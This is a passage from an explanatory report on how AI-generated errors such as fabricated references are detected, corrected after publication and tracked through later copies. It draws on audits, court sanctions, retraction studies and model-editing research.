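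People checking flagged references have had to clear many false alarms. Denny and colleagues searched by hand for 464 suspicious references and confirmed their suspicion for 30, or 6 percent. At EMNLP, GPTZero's software screens the references of every submission, and senior committee members then examine every flag, as they do at ACL. A single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection, and the conference may bar all of the paper's authors for 2026 and 2027. If the software raised false alarms as often as it did for Shi and colleagues, a paper with 40 real references would have about 19 flags, and the committee would have little time for each.

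Checking only the papers that show signs of AI writing can improve these odds. Suppose that a fifth of the papers in the example show such signs and contain 240 of the 300 fabricated references. The checker then examines 20,000 references, catches 228 fabrications and raises about 198 false alarms, so 54 percent of its flags are right. But it does not examine the remaining papers, which contain the other 60 fabrications.

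Miscitations are more common, so a larger share of a checker's flags would be correct. Liu and colleagues cite a review that found major errors in 11.9 percent of citations in medical articles. At that rate, a checker as accurate as the one in the example would be right in 93 percent of its flags. But claim checkers are not yet that accurate. In Mocan and colleagues' trial, the checker rated 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" when the annotator considered them fully supported.

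### Looking for errors that nobody has described

Most of these checks start from a description of the error. A program that searches for missing works will not detect that a model copies figures from the wrong row when a table runs over a page break. To find unknown failure modes like this, someone can give experts randomly chosen passages, including ones that passed every check, along with the sources. The experts look for errors of any kind and describe them in their own words. When several descriptions match, they have found a failure mode, and an engineer can write a check for it.

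The selection has to be random because flagged passages mostly contain the errors that the flags were designed to catch. A random sample also shows how common a new error is. The question also has to be open, because a fixed list of categories encourages reviewers to put an unfamiliar error under a familiar heading. In Liu and colleagues' test, the models scored near zero on uncategorised errors, which may be an example of this, though there were only 18 such cases and the category was vague.

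Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not match the publisher's database. Coders opened the papers, and the most common finding, in 229 cases, was that the printed reference was right and the publisher's data were wrong. A program that relied on those data would have marked these correct references as errors. The 828 references were not a random sample, so they do not show how common the problem is elsewhere.

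The main drawback of random sampling is the amount of expert time it takes. Suppose that the table error affects one page in 1,000. By the rule of three, experts must read about 3,000 pages for a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once. One wrong figure looks like an isolated slip. If experts need three examples to notice a pattern, they must read about 6,300 pages for the same chance. At half an hour per page, including the time to open the sources, that is 3,150 hours, or almost two years of full-time work for one person. If the experts recognise only half of the errors they read, the time doubles.

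More common errors take much less reading to find. A failure that affects one page in 50 should appear about six times in 300 pages, which take 150 hours to read. But random reading is a poor way to find the 15 fabricated references that the checker missed in the earlier example, because they are scattered among 98,718 unflagged references. A random sample of 300 would have less than a 5 percent chance of including any of them.

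Experts also need the right sources and enough knowledge to question what they read. But once they have discovered a kind of error, a program can search for it in every new text with almost no extra effort, as screening programs now do for "vegetative electron microscopy".

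## Evidence on correcting errors after publication

A program can keep a known error out of new texts, but the texts that already contain it stay wrong until somebody corrects them. In the clinic example, a full correction would take six steps:

1. Someone compares the 38 percent with the ministry's survey and confirms that the figure should be 21.
2. The charity corrects its report and tells readers what it changed.
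3. Someone finds the newspaper article, the grant application and the thesis that repeated the figure.
4. Someone tells the newspaper, the funder and the university, and they correct or annotate their copies.
5. Search engines and databases replace their stored versions or mark them as corrected.
6. Developers deal with any model that learned the figure in training.

A later withdrawal leaves an error in more texts, because the copies already made remain. In the branching model described earlier, on average each text leads to 0.8 copies and an error ends up in five texts. If the charity withdraws its report before anyone copies it, no text with the error remains. If half of the direct copies already exist, the error still ends up in two texts on average (0.4 × 5), and if all of them exist, in four (0.8 × 5).

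### Fixing the original

By February 2026, publishers had acted on fewer than 2 percent of the 2,810 papers in which the *Lancet* audit flagged references as fabricated. Some of those references were real. Topaz and colleagues did not publish the audit until May, so most publishers had probably not heard about the flagged references, and the newest papers had been out for only a few weeks. The figure is therefore good evidence that publishers rarely find and correct such errors unprompted. Measuring how they respond to a list of errors would require a second count some months after the audit's publication.

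When an outsider exposes errors in a prominent document, its publisher usually has to respond. Going by the dates in the AI Incident Database, KPMG's report on agentic AI had been public for about seven and a half months before GPTZero exposed its errors. When KPMG withdrew it, a spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* said the firm expected staff to validate content and verify sources. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not list the false claims or mention the trade publications that had repeated some of the report's content. KPMG had also issued local versions, including a Belgian one that GPTZero describes as nearly identical, so it had several versions to remove.

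Withdrawing a report stops new readers from copying it, but people who have already cited it have a dead link and no way to learn which claims were wrong. Withdrawal also removes the sound parts, such as the 12 KPMG claims for which GPTZero had found support.

In July 2025, an Australian government department published a Deloitte report for which it had paid about A$440,000. The report reviewed the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the cited works did not exist. In October, the department replaced the report with a revised version that included a note on the changes. Deloitte had corrected citations, amended an inaccurate summary of a court case and made the text clearer. It maintained that the findings were unaffected, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and refunded part of the fee.

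Readers of the new version can tell that the report changed, and roughly where. But Rudge pointed out that in some places several real references had replaced a single invented one, which suggested that the original claim had never been based on a particular source. Better references can make such a claim look well supported even if nobody has tested it.

In a Nevada lawsuit, the correction itself contained errors. Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, represented a woman suing several brothels. A local lawyer working with them used AI to prepare a motion, and the opposing side pointed out that some of the cited sources and quotations did not exist. The woman's lawyers called these complaints quibbling and amended the motion only after the other side had also found misquotations in her next brief. Judge Andrew Gordon found that the amended motion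 "still contained AI hallucinations", struck the filings and refused to reconsider the case.

Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026), which is openly hostile to NCOSE, has "more fake cases" in its headline. The judge's wording could refer either to new errors or to ones the lawyers had overlooked. Either way, the opposing side's brief had given them a list of the errors, and they did not use it properly. One of them told the court that the NCOSE lawyers had not read that brief, even when they were asked to review the reply to it.

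According to *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell handled a similar problem much better. After opposing lawyers reported errors in an emergency motion, the firm did a thorough review, listed the errors for the court and promised a corrected version. It also disclosed errors in its earlier filings. Few organisations look beyond the document that drew the complaint, although a process that missed one error has probably missed others.

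Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025) reports that Judge Julie Robinson allowed lawyers in a patent case to delete false citations from their brief but not to add any material. This prevented the correction from introducing another invented case, though deleting citations may leave an argument without support.

Correcting every false reference may not be enough if the false ones influenced a decision. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* describes an appeal over a court order that blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes. The order contained invented citations, and one appeal judge asked whether the panel could be confident that these citations had not swayed the lower court.

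### Responses to 9,705 incidents

These cases are unusual because outsiders examined the responses closely. For a broader picture, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. GPT-5 mini extracted the responses that each article reported. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting fault removed nine more. The model then sorted the responses in the other 6,893 into 32 types, with up to five types per article. The ranges below cover the three databases:

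| Response | Share of classified articles |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

The low figure for denial is probably an underestimate. News articles rarely report that an organisation stayed silent, and the researchers used the first article linked to each incident, which may have appeared before the organisation responded. The study can therefore miss later corrections too. The researchers acknowledge that a reported response may be only a promise.

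The incidents include deepfakes, facial recognition and many other problems, so these shares are not specific to responses to false text. None of the 32 types is specifically about finding and correcting later texts that repeated a false statement, and the study therefore cannot show how often anyone takes the third and fourth steps of a full correction.

The researchers also had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare a sample of 375 extracted statements with the original articles. It classified 325 (87 percent) as faithful. Most of the others had lost a hedge or an attribution, the kind of detail that disappeared quickly from Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. A database of corrections compiled this way could record "the company says it fixed the error" as "the company fixed the error".

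### Reaching later texts and databases

Courts have occasionally required people to notify those affected by an error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He also ordered them to write to every judge the brief had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

Science has a more regular system for correcting errors. A journal that retracts a paper publishes a notice, and databases can mark the paper as retracted. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity for the publisher Taylor & Francis, argues in *When Errors Become Consensus* that retractions seldom reach the people who reuse a finding. Hu's main example is a paper on a trial of omega-3 supplements for chronic lung disease, which the journal retracted in 2008 because the data were falsified.

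Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) traced the citations of that trial in *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*. Of the 112 post-retraction citations whose wording they could examine, 107 (96 percent) did not mention the retraction. Databases were part of the problem, since only one of the eight they tested consistently led readers to the full retraction notice.

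Schneider and colleagues counted 2,542 articles that cited the papers citing the trial. Hu writes that the trial's claims had spread into thousands of such articles, but an article can cite a paper without repeating everything in it. Schneider and colleagues examined 152 of the more likely cases and found that 23 might have passed on the false findings. The trial was a single, notorious case of fraud, so these numbers are a poor guide to how an ordinary mistake spreads. They are better evidence that a notice can exist for 11 years without most citing authors mentioning it.

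A fabricated reference is even harder to retract than a fraudulent paper, because there is no journal to issue a notice. For example, the Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts" exists only because real papers cite that title. For the entry to be removed, Google must delete it or the journals must correct every paper that cites it.

Models can overlook retractions too. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems. It assessed each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They then asked the model whether 61 claims from such papers were true, repeating each question ten times, and it answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

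GPT-4o mini is a small model by current standards. A model that searches the web could find a retraction notice, but that would help only if the search returned the notice along with the paper. In the omega-3 case, the databases mostly failed to link the two.

### When other sources keep supplying the error

Suppose that the charity corrects its report but the newspaper does not. Yi Liu tested a similar situation in a second experiment in *When Generated Information Returns*, using articles from the simulated communities of model writers. Some of these articles reported the false version of an event without endorsing or rejecting it. The experiment had three steps:

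1. Liu replaced the false detail with a vague phrase of the same length. For instance, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". The correct version, the hedges and the rest of the article stayed the same.
2. Two models, GLM and DeepSeek, checked that each edit had preserved everything else.
3. The same two models then wrote new articles, once from the original texts and once from the edited ones. In both cases they also received outside accounts that contained the false detail.

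Liu took two samples of 48 new articles per condition, covering 12 facts, and two models marked them. The table gives the number that contained the complete false claim without rejecting it:

| Sample and marker | Original texts | False detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| First sample, marked by GLM | 35 | 36 |
| First sample, marked by Qwen | 38 | 34 |
| Second sample, marked by GLM | 36 | 36 |
| Second sample, marked by Qwen | 34 | 35 |

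Removing the detail made almost no difference overall. In the Houston example, one new article contained, word for word, the statement that Liu had edited out of the earlier text. The model could include the city again because the outside accounts still mentioned it.

The experiment understates what a thorough edit could achieve. Only 28 of the 60 earlier articles, including those on three additional facts used in development, had an edit that passed the checks. For 13 of the 30 combinations of fact and model, the "edited" texts were therefore identical to the originals, and these cases stayed in the totals. An exception among the additional facts involved a false quotation. In both samples, GLM repeated it in both of its articles when the earlier texts contained it and in neither when they did not. DeepSeek's results for this quotation differed between samples.

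Liu did not test what happens when an explicit correction replaces the error, or when the outside sources are corrected too. But the results suggest that correcting one document will have little effect on later writers who can still find the error elsewhere. Liu proposes that retrieval systems record which texts derive from which, so that several rewrites of one account do not count as independent evidence. Such a record would also give the charity a list of people to notify.

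### Removing a fact from a model

If a model learned the 38 percent figure in training, correcting every web page will not remove it from the model. The developer can train a new model without the false texts, but that is far too expensive for correcting a single figure. The developer can also give the model a correct document through retrieval. Researchers have also tried to change individual facts inside a trained model.

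Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, identified weights involved in recalling a fact and altered them so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, found that edited models often failed to change related facts consistently. A model edited to say that 21 percent of the province's clinics lack reliable electricity might still write elsewhere that more than a third do.

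Other methods, known as unlearning, aim to remove information without replacing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the information was gone by retraining models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asking about others that could not be worked out from the first group. For facts learned in pre-training, retraining recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

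Hiding an unintended error may be good enough, since nobody is trying to recover it. It is less clear whether later training for another purpose could bring the error back by accident. All these methods also require someone to tell the developer about the false fact, and each developer would have to repeat the work for its own models. Hu writes that AI models remain largely outside the systems publishers use to pass on corrections.

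### Who is liable for a repeated error

The lawyers who sign a court filing are responsible for it. According to a court staff summary of the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the violation was signing and filing briefs that contained invented material. The lawyers made matters worse by giving the court false explanations, including in a motion to correct the brief.

The Nevada case comes closer to a ruling on repeating false citations. The woman's lawyers asked Judge Gordon to punish only the local lawyer who had used AI. The judge refused because six NCOSE lawyers were also on the case and shared responsibility for checking the citations. Someone who passes on a colleague's false citation can therefore face sanctions without having used a model.

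A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misled by a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. OpenAI, by contrast, won a defamation case in Georgia in 2025 over a false ChatGPT answer about the radio host Mark Walters. The journalist who received the answer checked it and did not publish it, so the court did not have to decide who would have been liable if the claim had spread.

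None of these rulings covers a newspaper that repeats a charity's false statistic in good faith. Even where the rules are clear, punishment may not change behaviour. Rodriguez (2026) reviewed decisions under Rule 11, which lets US federal courts punish lawyers for improper filings, and found that judges treated invented citations inconsistently and that sanctions had not deterred lawyers from submitting them.

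### Rules to interrupt the spread

Legal scholar Eldar Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, argues that the law deals with individual mistakes when the greater danger is that other professionals will reuse them. Haber proposes intervening at five stages:

| Stage | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stop the model from making the error | Retrieval and built-in fact-checking |
| Containment | Catch the error before anyone uses it | A user must confirm having checked the text before exporting it |
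| Control | Keep the error from becoming authoritative | Courts train clerks to recognise typical inventions |
| Mitigation | Limit the damage once a decision rests on the error | Legal citation services and medical record systems track known AI errors |
| Resilience | Adapt the rules to new failures | Licensing boards update their guidance every two years |

Haber also proposes a national centre to collect anonymous reports of AI errors, as aviation authorities do for safety problems. This could help identify unknown failure modes, because errors that seem isolated at different firms might follow the same pattern.

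The proposed mitigation fits the evidence on correction well. Lawyers already use citation services to look up cases, so a warning there would reach people who had never seen the original brief. Haber recognises that someone would have to decide which errors are serious enough to track, and that too many warnings could overwhelm users or put them off useful tools. Any such system would also largely leave out people who use consumer chatbots.

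Extra checks also take time. Haber cites an experiment, published by the consulting firm Accenture, in which people caught more errors when the software highlighted possible ones. They still identified only 54 percent of omissions, and investigating inaccuracies lengthened the task by up to 61 percent.

Haber overstates part of the problem. Someone caught the invented citations in all 979 court cases that Haber treats as proof that fabrications easily escape review. Haber also claims that hallucinations increase as models improve, contrary to the *International AI Safety Report*. The argument for interrupting the spread depends on errors continuing to circulate after someone has exposed them, as the retracted trial did, and not on either of these claims.

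### Whether correction can keep pace

Hu argues that science corrects itself only if corrections keep up with new errors, and that slow publishing used to give them time to do so. Hu believes that paper mills and language models now produce flawed claims faster than editors can remove them. Each repetition also makes a claim look better supported, which Hu calls "synthetic consensus". Hu wants publishers and AI companies to build shared systems that spread corrections as widely as the original claims, and discloses a role in two such projects.

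Hu does not measure either rate, and the opposite argument is also plausible, because language models have made errors easier to check for as well as easier to produce. The *Lancet* audit covered far more references than any team of editors could have looked up by hand, and GPTZero found the KPMG report with an automated search for documents with false citations. If checking becomes easy enough, editors could find errors within days that would once have remained for years.

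The disagreement depends on whether editors can make more corrections when more errors are found. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 new errors enter a body of literature each month. If people correct 2 percent of the outstanding errors each month, the number outstanding eventually settles at 100 / 0.02 = 5,000. If easier checking raises the share to 20 percent, it settles at 500. But if editors can process only 20 corrections a month, the backlog grows by 80 every month without limit, even if better detection finds more of the errors.

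Making errors easier to check for therefore helps only if the later steps also speed up. After a program flags a reference, someone has to confirm the error, hear from the authors, decide whether the conclusions still hold and publish a notice. Automating these decisions would be risky, since some checkers wrongly flag almost half of the real references they examine. There is also little money or credit for correcting errors. In a reply to a reader, Hu calls correction a public good, because everyone benefits from it and almost nobody is rewarded for doing it.

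Programs could take over more of the search for copies. If the newspaper article links to the charity's report, a search for pages with that link would find the article in seconds. That search would miss the grant application, which credits the newspaper and which the funder may never publish.
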